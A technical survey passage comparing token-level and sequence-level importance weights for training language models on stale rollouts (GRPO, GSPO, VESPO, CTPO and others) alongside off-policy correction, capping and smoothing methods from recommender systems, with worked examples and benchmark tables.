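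A_t = δ_t + Σ_{j>t} w̄_j · δ_j

Suppose a later token was a mistake that lowered the predicted reward by 0.5, and the current policy is only 0.8 times as likely to make it. The mistake then lowers the advantages of earlier tokens by 0.4 instead of 0.5. COPC combines these advantages with SAO's mask on the token's own ratio. Methods without a critic, such as GRPO, have no step-by-step predictions to reweight.

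The two corrections interact. If the weight is off by Δ and the advantage by e, the error in their product is

(w + Δ)(A + e) − wA = Δ · A + w · e + Δ · e

The last term can add to the other errors or cancel part of them, so the best setting for one correction depends on the other. Hu and colleagues tested this with rollouts 8, 12 and 16 updates old. At all three ages, loosening the range for the advantages improved accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition when the mask was strict but reduced it when the mask was loose.

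COPC scored 50.3% on the mathematics tasks and 44.6% on search, ahead of AReaL by 2.0 and 2.8 points. Without the correction to the advantages, it scored 48.1% and 40.8%, so most of its lead over the other methods comes from the correction. COPC remained stable on search, where most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training. Each step took about 1% longer than in asynchronous PPO and was 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO. The experiments used one model per task, with three or four billion parameters.

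Its final accuracy on AIME 2025 was similar whether the rollouts were 8 or 64 updates old. Li and colleagues' capped weight failed after 11 updates on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but their runs used a different optimiser, different tasks and no correction to the advantages. Their sampler also never received new model weights, whereas a sampler that is always 64 updates behind still receives them. The age of a rollout alone therefore doesn't show whether a truncated weight will be enough.

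## One weight per token or one per sequence

Most corrections for stale and mismatched rollouts weight each token by its own ratio. This ratio has low variance, but it doesn't account for the prefix, which was also sampled from μ. The product of all the token ratios is the exact weight when the whole response is treated as one action, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the response.

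Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and training has made each of them 1% more likely, so that every token ratio is 1.01:

| Weight | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | w_t | 1.01 |
| Product | W = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_T | about 21,000 |
| Geometric mean | s = W^(1/T) | 1.01 |

All three numbers measure the same change in the policy. Each token's probability has barely changed, but the policy is now 21,000 times as likely to write the whole response. PPO's usual clipping range would leave every token's gradient intact, while a cap of 2 on the product of the token ratios would remove nearly all of the response's weight.

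### What each weight corrects

The essay *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* lists three ways in which old data differ from fresh data. For any given token, μ chose the token, μ wrote the prefix before it, and μ wrote the rest of the response, so the reward reflects how the old policy continued. The ratios that a weight includes determine which of these differences it corrects:

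| Ratios in the weight | Choice of token | Prefix | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This token only | Yes | No | No |
| This token and all earlier ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| This token and all later ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| All tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |

PPO and GRPO use the first row and rely on clipping to keep the other two differences small. The usual justification is that when all the ratios are close to 1, a sum approximates their product:

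W ≈ 1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (w_T − 1)

A sequence's ratio is the product of its token ratios, which can be approximated as 1 plus the sum of each token ratio's difference from 1. For three tokens with ratios of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the approximation gives 1.60 and the product is 1.62. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.0001, it gives 1.100 and the product is 1.105. With ratios of 1.01, it gives 11, but the product is about 21,000. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* uses this approximation to justify training on token ratios when the reward belongs to the whole response. The argument holds only if both staleness and the mismatch between sampler and trainer are small.

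*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to first order, the exact method adjusts each token's gradient for the change in every token's ratio, while the token-level method adjusts it only for the change in that token's own ratio. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the token-level method therefore keeps 1,000 of a million adjustment terms. The missing terms are negligible when the new policy is close to the old one, but they add up in long responses when it is far from it.

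### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced the best-known sequence-level alternative, GSPO, at Alibaba's Qwen team. It keeps GRPO's advantages but gives each response a single ratio, the geometric mean s. The objective for one prompt is

(1/G) Σ_i min( s_i · A_i, clip(s_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

so clipping stops the gradient for a whole response instead of for individual tokens.

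"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" gives two reasons for using one weight per sequence. The first is that GRPO misuses importance sampling by drawing only one token from each next-token distribution, when the method relies on averaging over many samples. This argument is weak, since a recommender's log also contains only one choice for most contexts, and IPS still works because the errors average out across rows. The second reason is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction should too. That agrees with treating a response as one action, but it supports using the product of the token ratios, not their geometric mean. The reasons for taking the T-th root are practical. It keeps a few tokens from dominating the weight and allows one clipping range for responses of all lengths.

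Without clipping, the two gradients differ only in where the ratio appears:

GRPO: (1/G) Σ_i A_i · (1/T_i) Σ_t w_{i,t} · ∇ log π(token t)

GSPO: (1/G) Σ_i A_i · s_i · (1/T_i) Σ_t ∇ log π(token t)

GRPO gives each token its own weight, while GSPO gives all tokens in a response the same weight, s. With the settings that Zheng and colleagues use, the clipping range for s is 0.9997 to 1.0004, so any response inside it has a weight of almost exactly 1. GSPO is therefore close to an unweighted policy gradient that drops whole responses when s moves too far from 1. Removing the weight while keeping the clipping should change little.

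### What the narrow range means

GSPO's range is hundreds of times narrower than PPO's, but it applies to an average over the whole response. Raising its limits to the power T gives the range it allows for the product:

| Response length | Lower limit on the product | Upper limit on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.09 | 25 |

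For a response of about 1,000 tokens, GSPO is roughly equivalent to PPO with a slightly wider clipping range applied to the probability ratio of the entire response. It is much stricter with short responses and much looser with long ones.

*Rethinking GSPO* (Liu, 2025) interprets the clipping range in terms of *perplexity*, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so GSPO's ratio equals the old policy's perplexity on the response divided by the new policy's. A good response stops contributing to the gradient once its perplexity has fallen by 0.04%, and a bad one once its perplexity has risen by 0.03%.

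Taking the geometric mean also reduces noise. If the tokens' log ratios are independent, the variance of log s is 1/T times that of a single token's log ratio. Liu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on responses averaging 817 tokens, and the measured variance differed from this prediction by a factor of 3.1. He attributes the difference to correlated tokens and varying response lengths.

GSPO and GRPO can clip the same response very differently. If one token in a good 1,000-token response has doubled in probability and the rest haven't changed, GRPO stops the gradient for that token and trains on the other 999. GSPO drops the entire response, because the geometric mean of the ratios is 2^(1/1000), or about 1.0007, which is above its clipping limit. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.5 and the other half have a ratio of 1/1.5, the geometric mean is exactly 1, so GSPO trains on every token,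 while GRPO stops the gradient for half of them.

Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet improved the model more with the same amount of computation. They take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. GSPO's clipping range is so narrow that frequent clipping is expected. Because the responses were sampled from μ, the average log ratio per token is minus the KL divergence from μ to π. In the earlier example with a chi-squared divergence of 0.001 per token, this average is about −0.0005, which is past GSPO's lower limit, so a typical response with a negative advantage would have no effect on training.

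### Mixture-of-experts models

The strongest case for GSPO concerns mixture-of-experts models. Zheng and colleagues trained a model based on the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. After each gradient update, about 10% of the experts (parts of the network) that the model activated for the same response changed. Token ratios then fluctuated so much that GRPO did not converge properly.

The team's earlier remedy was *Routing Replay*, which stores the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. This takes extra memory and communication and can limit what the model learns. GSPO trained stably without it. The comparison split each batch into four minibatches and clipped GRPO's ratios to between 0.8 and 1.27, a range the team had tuned. GSPO had higher training rewards and better results on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though GRPO used Routing Replay. The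 paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give final scores. The team also used GSPO to train the Qwen3 models released in 2025.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a later paper from the same team, weakens the case for changing the ratio. It returns to token ratios and reports experiments, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. When each batch was used for one update, the plain policy gradient with token weights was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, stability required both clipping and Routing Replay. According to the paper, replay keeps token ratios close to 1, where the sum approximates the product. But it also changes the target policy, because the trained model would normally choose its own experts.

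Zheng and colleagues also suggest that GSPO could use the sampler's probabilities directly, without recomputing them in the trainer, because averaging over a response makes precision errors less important, but they do not test this. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but it does not remove a consistent error. If the trainer's log-probabilities were consistently 0.0004 higher per token than the sampler's, the ratio would be at the upper clipping limit before the first update.

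### The objection to length normalisation

Shen and colleagues object that the T-th root makes GSPO's ratio something other than an importance weight. Any function of the product that replaces the exact weight corrects the data towards some distribution, though not necessarily towards π. For GSPO, that distribution is proportional to

μ^(1 − 1/T) · π^(1/T)

With one token, this is π. With 1,000 tokens, μ has an exponent of 0.999 and π an exponent of 0.001, so there is almost no correction. GSPO's weighting gets closer to no weighting as the response gets longer.

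The root also removes the effect of length on the weight. If every token ratio is 1.01, the product is 2.7 for 100 tokens and 21,000 for 1,000 tokens, but GSPO gives both responses a weight of 1.01. The objection is mathematically correct, but it matters less if GSPO's benefit comes from deciding which responses to drop. For that purpose, the geometric mean measures the average change per token, and a team may reasonably want to apply the same limit to that change at every length.

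Shen and colleagues' method, VESPO, uses the full product without a root. It multiplies the gradient by a smooth function of W that equals 1 when the policies agree and falls towards zero as W grows, much like zero capping without the sudden jump. They tested length normalisation by applying the same function to the T-th root of W. Training collapsed around step 350, and with the √T-th root, the gradient spiked periodically. They conclude that normalisation lets long responses dominate the update and pushes the model towards even longer ones.

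A simpler explanation for the collapse is that the test removed the limit on stale data. VESPO has no separate clipping range, so only its smooth function limits stale responses. The T-th root is nearly always close to 1, where the function is also close to 1. With W at 21,000, for example, VESPO reduces the weight to practically zero, while the normalised version leaves it at 0.99 for a positive advantage. GSPO retains a limit on stale data through its narrow clipping range.

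Their direct comparison is more informative. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics and split each batch into 4 to 64 minibatches, so that the last updates used increasingly stale data. Average accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Minibatches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
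| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 61.8 |

GSPO scored higher than GRPO with up to 16 minibatches and slightly lower with more. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they do not reflect some failures. With four minibatches, GSPO's responses grew to more than 3,000 tokens and training collapsed around step 1,200. VESPO stayed stable throughout, so the full product can be used for long responses if a function suppresses its extreme values. The results do not separate the effect of using the product from the effect of replacing a hard limit with a smooth one.

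### Credit for single tokens

Min, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*. A few tokens often determine whether a solution is correct, but GSPO cannot give them more credit because it assigns the same ratio and the same advantage to every token in a response.

GRPO does not identify the decisive tokens either. It gives every token in a response the same advantage, and a token's ratio measures how far its probability has moved since sampling, not how much the token contributed to the answer. At the first gradient step, all the ratios are 1 and the two methods give the same update.

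Credit for individual tokens has to come from the advantage, for example from a critic. Zheng and colleagues provide a variant, GSPO-token, that combines one ratio per response with a separate advantage for each token. It is meant for settings such as multi-turn conversations, and it is identical to GSPO when all tokens in a response have the same advantage.

### Ratios that cover the prefix

Zhang and colleagues weight each token by the product of its own ratio and all earlier ones:

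ρ_t = w₁ · w₂ · … · w_t

This weight measures how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to write the response up to and including token t. In the 1,000-token example, the weight is 1.01 for the first token, 2.7 for the hundredth, 145 for the five-hundredth and about 21,000 for the last.

If the advantage depends only on the text so far, leaving out the later ratios reduces variance without adding bias, because their product averages 1 under μ given the prefix. When the two policies are close, the full product has about ten times the variance of the prefix product at token 100 of 1,000, but the difference disappears towards the end of the response.

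The proof does not cover the method as Zhang and colleagues run it. As in GRPO, they give every token the advantage of the complete response, which depends on the later tokens. The prefix product corrects for sampling the prefix and the current token from the old policy, but not for sampling the later tokens from it. An exact correction would require either the later tokens' ratios as well or an advantage estimated for the current policy's continuations.

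Clipping also has to change, because the prefix product spreads out as the response gets longer. If the log ratios are independent, the standard deviation of log ρ_t grows in proportion to √t, and measurements during training closely followed that curve. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, almost no early tokens were clipped but up to 20% of late ones were. The full method, Cumulative Token Policy Optimization (CTPO), therefore widens its limits with position:

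e^(−0.025√t) ≤ ρ_t ≤ e^(0.05√t)

| Position | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 4.9 |

With these limits, the method clipped about 5% to 10% of tokens at most positions. The √t rule suits random changes that partly cancel out, but steady changes in one direction add up in proportion to t. If the response with ratios of 1.01 has a positive advantage, CTPO trains on only the first 25 tokens, while GRPO would train on all 1,000 and GSPO on none.

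Zhang and colleagues tested CTPO on mathematics problems that the model could solve by writing and running Python code in up to five turns. With Qwen3-4B, the average score across four competitions was 51.4% for CTPO, 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3-14B, it was 58.8% for CTPO, 55.5% for GSPO and 54.6% for GRPO.

Another test suggests that the widening range matters more than the prefix product. With a fixed range, the 14B model averaged 55.7%, almost the same as GSPO. About three quarters of the gain from the widening range came from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 65.0%.

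### Segments and mixtures

Another compromise is to give each part of a response its own ratio. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) divides responses where the model was most uncertain about the next token. It measures the entropy at each position during sampling, smooths it, and places boundaries at high peaks at least 64 tokens apart. Each segment's ratio is the geometric mean of its token ratios, and clipping applies to each segment separately. If one token doubles in probability and the others stay the same, the ratio rises to 1.011 for a 64-token segment, but only to 1.0007 for a 1,000-token response with a single ratio.

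HISPO also gives segments with higher average entropy a larger share of the advantage. For example, two segments with average entropies of 0.2 and 0.6 would get 40% and 60%, regardless of their lengths. The experiments did not separate the effect of this weighting from that of the segment ratios.

Lai-Dang and Shin trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by updating only a small set of added parameters. On six benchmarks, HISPO averaged 28.5% accuracy and GSPO averaged 27.1%. When they sampled new answers from the same two models, HISPO's lead shrank from 1.3 points to 0.25 (95% interval −1.5 to +2.0), so the lead may be due to chance.

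Min and colleagues instead mix the two kinds of ratio. Dynamic Hybrid Policy Optimization (DHPO) gives each token the weight

a · w_t + (1 − a) · s

where a is either 0.5 or larger for tokens at which the model is more uncertain. DHPO clips each ratio separately before mixing them, with a range of 0.8 to 1.28 for both. This range is so wide for a geometric mean that the sequence ratio will almost never reach its limits, and s stays close to 1.

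As a result, tokens that GRPO would drop still contribute to the gradient. If a = 0.5 and a token has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5, clipping stops the gradient of its token ratio, but the sequence part still contributes about 0.5. DHPO's improvement over GRPO may come from this remaining gradient, since CISPO is also designed to keep tokens that PPO would drop. A version that clipped the mixed ratio reached similar final accuracy with larger fluctuations during training.

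### How the methods compare

The next table gives average accuracy in percent. The benchmarks differ between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. For DHPO, the table shows the better of the two versions.

| Model | GRPO | GSPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.8 | 26.7 | VESPO: 28.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.6 | 56.4 | VESPO: 60.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 57.0 | 59.1 | VESPO: 70.0 |
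| Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 | CTPO: 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 | CTPO: 58.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.8 | 27.1 | HISPO: 28.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7 | 39.3 | DHPO: 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.1 | 53.6 | DHPO: 55.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 54.8 | 55.4 | DHPO: 59.7 |

The last column is the least reliable, because each team was testing its own method. None of the teams had an obvious reason to favour either GRPO or GSPO over the other. GSPO scored higher in seven of the nine comparisons, but the median difference was only 0.6 points. Its lead on the mixture-of-experts model was 2.1 points in one study and 0.6 in the other, much smaller than one would expect from the GSPO paper's account of GRPO's instability.

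CISPO's results are clearer evidence that token ratios are less reliable in mixture-of-experts models. In tests by Min and colleagues, CISPO beat GSPO by 4.5 points on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 on a 4-billion-parameter model, neither of which uses experts. On the mixture-of-experts model, it scored 3 points lower than GSPO and was the worst method tested. When Shen and colleagues tested CISPO on the same mixture-of-experts model, it collapsed around step 280 and scored 48.7%, compared with 59.1% for GSPO.

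### Ten factors per weight in a music recommender

Designers of recommender systems face the same choice when they optimise for a whole session. YouTube's one-step weight corresponds to a token ratio. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, the music study mentioned earlier, from the Russian internet company VK, tests whether adding more ratios helps.

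The system, trained on the Yambda-5B dataset, recommends one track at a time and receives the user's response before choosing the next. A track earns 1 point for a like plus 0.1 times the share of the track that the user played. Each later reward in the session counts 10% less than the one before.

The weight for the recommendation at step t multiplies up to K ratios, starting with the current one:

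min( w_t · w_{t+1} · … · w_{t+K−1}, c )

This choice is the opposite of CTPO's because it includes later ratios and leaves out earlier ones. It therefore corrects for how the session continued but not for how the user reached that point. According to the paper, training on whole sessions avoids the bias from ignoring how often each policy reaches a given state. Leaving out the earlier ratios brings that bias back.

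The study estimates reward per session with capped IPS, with its feedback model alone, and with a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from the model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct their errors on the logged data. All runs in the next table that use weights have a cap of 0.5:

| Ratios per weight | Capped IPS | Feedback model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 1.290 | 0.5315 | 0.6130 |
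| 1 | 1.411 | 0.5385 | 0.6250 |
| 5 | 1.473 | 0.5390 | 0.6292 |
| 10 | 1.468 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |
| 15 | 1.454 | 0.5395 | 0.6295 |

The researchers chose ten ratios. Using one ratio instead of no weights raised the doubly robust estimate by 0.0120, and going from one ratio to ten raised it by another 0.0056, so most of the gain comes from the one-step weight that YouTube already used. Without weights, the policy's estimate was below the 0.6184 of a simpler model trained to predict only tracks that users liked or played to the end.

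They then varied the cap, with ten ratios per weight. The last column gives the share of logged recommendations that the policy ranked in its top 100 out of 500,000 tracks:

| Cap | Capped IPS | Feedback model | Doubly robust | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.468 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 | 30.9% |
| 1 | 1.456 | 0.5388 | 0.6295 | 30.5% |
| 5 | 1.270 | 0.5364 | 0.6249 | 29.0% |
| 10 | 1.161 | 0.5352 | 0.6306 | 28.1% |

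The paper uses a cap of 0.5, but the doubly robust estimate doesn't support that choice, because it is 0.6306 at caps of both 0.5 and 10. The estimate is lower at a cap of 5, and noise is the only obvious explanation. The difference between the estimates at 5 and 10 is as large as the gain from using ten ratios instead of one, and the paper gives no margin of error for either. The last column favours 0.5 but is weak evidence, since a policy that copies the old system does well on it.

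A cap of 0.5 with self-normalisation makes many weights equal, so it also limits the effect of the extra ratios. If ten successive ratios are all 1.1, their product is 2.6, which the cap reduces to 0.5. A single ratio of 1.1 would get the same weight. If all ten are 0.9, the product is 0.35, while a single ratio of 0.9 would also be capped at 0.5. The later ratios can therefore only reduce the influence of sessions that the new policy would be unlikely to continue in the same way.

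A product of ratios is easier to manage here than in a language model because it has at most 15 factors instead of thousands. But a single recommendation can have a much larger ratio than a typical token, and three ratios of 20 multiply to 8,000. The researchers plan to compare their offline estimates with A/B tests on a short-video platform.

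## Variance control beyond a fixed cap

A fixed cap limits each weight based only on that weight's size. Researchers in both fields also reduce variance by subtracting a constant from the rewards, shrinking large weights gradually, limiting how uneven the weights are overall, or pooling data from similar outputs.

### Propensity overfitting

Training on the IPS estimate can fail even when every recorded propensity is correct. Suppose a site has 1,000 items, the old policy picked uniformly among them, and the log has one row for each of 1,000 users. If every item always earns a reward of 1, every policy has a true value of 1. But a flexible policy can memorise the log and show each user the item that the old policy showed them. Every row then has a weight of 1,000, so the IPS estimate is 1,000. If every reward is −1 instead, a policy that never repeats a logged choice gets the highest estimate,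 0, although its true value is −1.

Researchers call this *propensity overfitting*. The policy improves its estimate by changing the total weight of the logged rows, not by choosing better items. A cap of 100 would limit the first estimate to 100 but would not change the second, where the weights are zero.

Self-normalisation removes the incentive, because a weighted average of rewards that all equal 1 is 1 whatever the weights are. Its drawback is that it divides one sum over the whole log by another, so small batches don't give an unbiased gradient. BanditNet, a method by Joachims and colleagues, gets around this by subtracting a constant from every reward and training on ordinary IPS. The quotient rule shows why this works. If S is the average weight and V̂ is the self-normalised estimate, then

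∇V̂ = (1/S) · (1/n) Σ ∇w · (r − V̂)

The self-normalised gradient therefore points in the same direction as the IPS gradient computed with V̂ subtracted from every reward. When all rewards equal 1, V̂ is also 1 and the gradient is zero, as it should be.

*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a third method, the doubly robust estimator, has the same gradient as the other two if its reward model always predicts the same constant. In that case, the choice of constant matters more than the choice among the three methods.

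### The best constant to subtract

Write g for ∇ log π(y|x) and ‖g‖² for its squared length. The constant that minimises the variance of the gradient is

b = E_μ[w² · ‖g‖² · r] / E_μ[w² · ‖g‖²]

This is an average reward in which an output counts for more if it has a large weight and a large effect on the policy. In the two-item example, with the policy at π = (0.1, 0.9), item B gets 90% of the influence, so b is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56:

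| Constant subtracted | Average gradient | Variance of one row's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| 0.24, the average logged reward | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| 0.56, the best constant | 0.036 | 0.021 |

In simulated recommendation tasks with small training batches, Gupta and colleagues found that this constant produced better policies and less noisy gradients than IPS or BanditNet. A slightly different constant is best for estimating a policy's value. On logs from the fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, estimates using that constant had an average relative error of 10.8%, compared with 11.1% for self-normalisation and 12.8% for IPS. The standard deviation was almost 4 percentage points for both the constant and self-normalisation, so the data don't show which of the two is more accurate.

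GRPO's group mean is a special case of the formula. If the data come from the current policy, every w is 1, and if all responses also have gradients of similar length, b is the average reward. Neither condition holds with stale rollouts. In 2026, Huang and colleagues derived the best constant b for stale rollouts and arrived at the formula that recommender researchers had published two years earlier.

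Baselines are the same idea in both fields. The main practical difference is that a recommender's log usually has one output per context, so all users share a constant baseline. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, so it can subtract that prompt's average reward.

Computing the best constant for a language model requires the norm of each response's gradient. A simple implementation doubles the time spent computing gradients, but Huang's group reduced the overhead to 19% of the step time and 14% more memory. Substitutes that take less compute, such as the length of the response, did not reliably track the true gradient norms.

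Subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged only if the weights are uncapped. With the constant weight capped at 5 in the two-item example, subtracting 0.56 raises the average gradient from 0.012 to 0.034, close to the uncapped value of 0.036. This shift happens to help, but subtracting 1 would overshoot the uncapped value and give 0.052.

### Smooth alternatives to a cap

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, propose two estimators. One divides by μ^α instead of μ, as described earlier. The other raises the whole weight to a power α between 0 and 1:

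(1/n) Σ w^α · r

*Logarithmic smoothing*, from Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, is another alternative. For non-negative rewards, it estimates the value as

(1/n) Σ (1/λ) · log(1 + λ · w · r)

A larger λ shrinks large weights more. The table shows what each row contributes if its reward is 1:

| Original weight (power 1) | Cap of 100 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.1 | Logarithm, λ = 0.01 |
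|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 462 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1.6 | 69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.0001 |

The cap makes the two largest weights equal, while the smooth methods keep them different. Raising weights to a power between 0 and 1 also increases those below 1. With a power of 0.1, a weight 100 million times as large as another becomes only about six times as large.

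Aouali et al. motivate smoothing with the example of a shop that has 100 items. Item 1 has a click rate of 10%, and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with each later item. The old policy shows item 50, which has a rate of 5.1%, 95% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other items. A policy that always shows item 1 has a weight of 1,980 on the rows where that item appears. A cap of 100 lowers its estimated click rate from 10% to about 0.5%, so training chooses item 50 again.

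Smoothing also needs careful tuning in this example. With a power of 0.5, item 1 scores 0.2% and item 50 scores 5.0%. Item 1 wins only if the power is above about 0.91, just as capping requires a cap above about 1,010. However, smoothing avoids the flat region where differentiating through a cap gives a zero gradient.

Logarithmic smoothing has a stronger theoretical basis. Sakhi and colleagues looked for the way of limiting weights that gives the tightest guarantee on a policy's worst-case value. When the guarantee uses only the second moment and rewards are 0 or 1, max capping at 1/λ is optimal. For other rewards, the cap should apply to the product w · r. Their suggested λ is proportional to 1/√n, so the cap grows with √n, the rate that Ionides recommended for different reasons. Using all the moments leads to logarithmic smoothing and gives a guarantee that is at least as tight. *Sequential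 Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends the approach to logs that arrive in several batches.

During training, logarithmic smoothing multiplies ∇ log π by

w · r / (1 + λ · w · r)

For a reward of 1 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 50 at a weight of 100 and 99 at a weight of 10,000, and it never exceeds 100. The method is a gradual version of the fixed cap on weights in YouTube's recommender and in truncated importance sampling. It doesn't transfer directly to language model training with negative advantages, because the logarithm is undefined once λ · w · A reaches −1. With λ = 0.01 and an advantage of −1, that happens at a weight of 100.

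### Tempered weights for whole responses

The power w^α has a direct counterpart in language model training. In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) raise the product of a response's token ratios to the power α. They choose the largest α that keeps the effective sample size of each prompt's responses above a target, 85% of the group size, rather than fixing α in advance.

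Suppose that seven of eight responses have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 10,000:

| α | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.8 |

The target is 0.85 × 8 = 6.8, so TETPO would set α to about 0.1. If the original weights already met the target, TETPO would leave α at 1. The tempered weights correct the data towards a mixture proportional to π^α · μ^(1−α). GSPO's geometric mean corrects towards a mixture of the same form, but its α is always 1/T, even when the weights are nearly equal.

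After tempering, TETPO divides each weight by the group's average and applies PPO's clipping with a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The eighth response has a normalised weight of 2.1, so it contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive. Mohajer Hamidi's group list nonzero weights as one of the method's strengths but acknowledge that clipping can still remove a response's gradient.

They tested the method on rollouts between 1 and 32 updates old. The comparison included GEPO, which divides a response's probability by an average over its group, and M2PO, a token-masking method discussed below. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, was:

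| Model | GRPO | GSPO | GEPO | M2PO | TETPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 34.2 | 39.0 | 36.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

TETPO's lead of about two points is large compared with the variation between the three runs of each method. But the importance weights are inexact because the software recorded token probabilities before the sampler discarded unlikely tokens. If a token had a recorded probability of 0.6 and the sampler discarded all the alternatives, its true propensity was 1. The results therefore support tempering as a practical way to stabilise training, but they don't test the theory about which distribution the weights correct towards.

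Exponential smoothing and TETPO both raise the weight to a power. Exponential smoothing, the recommender estimator, uses one power for the whole log, while TETPO adjusts the power for each prompt.

### Penalising the spread of the weights

Another approach is to leave the individual weights alone and make their unevenness part of the training objective. Swaminathan and Joachims introduced this as *counterfactual risk minimisation* in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015). In terms of rewards, the objective that *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) sets out is to maximise

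V̂(π) − λ · √(variance of the weighted rewards / n)

where V̂ is the capped IPS estimate. The square root is the estimate's standard error, so the objective penalises policies whose value the log cannot measure precisely.

Consider the two-item example with the penalty but no cap, using the true click rates. With 100 rows and λ = 1, the best policy always shows B. With λ = 2, it shows B only 28% of the time, up from 10% under the old policy. With 10,000 rows, the best policy always shows B even at λ = 2. The penalty shrinks as the log grows, so it doesn't permanently disadvantage rare items as a fixed cap does.

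*Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023) interprets the variance term as a limit on how much the new policy can differ from the old one. It also describes a variant that penalises a Rényi divergence between the two policies. The second-order Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the second moment of the weights, so this penalty and the effective sample size measure nearly the same thing.

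In their 2023 paper on guarantees, Sakhi and colleagues raise two objections to the variance penalty. First, its theory includes quantities that nobody can compute, so practitioners replace them with the tunable λ and lose the guarantee. Second, practitioners choose λ by comparing policies on held-out data with the same noisy estimators that the penalty was meant to make safe. In some published experiments, the resulting policy was no better than the old one. *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* proposes penalising the distance between the new and old policies' parameters instead, which gave better results and was easier to use on large datasets.

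### Dropping tokens to reduce the second moment

M2PO, by Zheng, Zhao and Chen, limits the spread of token ratios in a batch of stale rollouts. As Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe it, the method computes (log w)² for each token, where w is the token's ratio, and drops the tokens with the largest values until the average falls below a threshold. The recommended threshold is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 0.82 or 1.22.

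Because the limit applies to an average, some extreme ratios can remain. Suppose a batch has 990 tokens with a ratio of 1.05 and ten with a ratio of 10. The average of (log w)² is 0.055. If all the tokens are eligible, dropping three of the ten large ones brings the average below a limit of 0.04, and the other seven stay in the batch with their full weight. A fixed cap of 2 would lower all ten of the large ratios to 2.

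M2PO's limit also does not control the variance of the exact sequence-level weight, only the spread of token weights. When ratios are close to 1, (log w)² is approximately (w − 1)², so its average is close to the chi-squared divergence per token. A divergence of 0.04 at each of 1,000 tokens would give the sequence-level weight a second moment of 1.04^1000, or about 10^17.

M2PO's results vary between studies. In the TETPO comparison, it was the second-best method on the Qwen model, although its accuracy declined after an early peak. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) treats M2PO as a strong baseline and reports that the paper's own method scored 1.4 points higher on average with very stale data.

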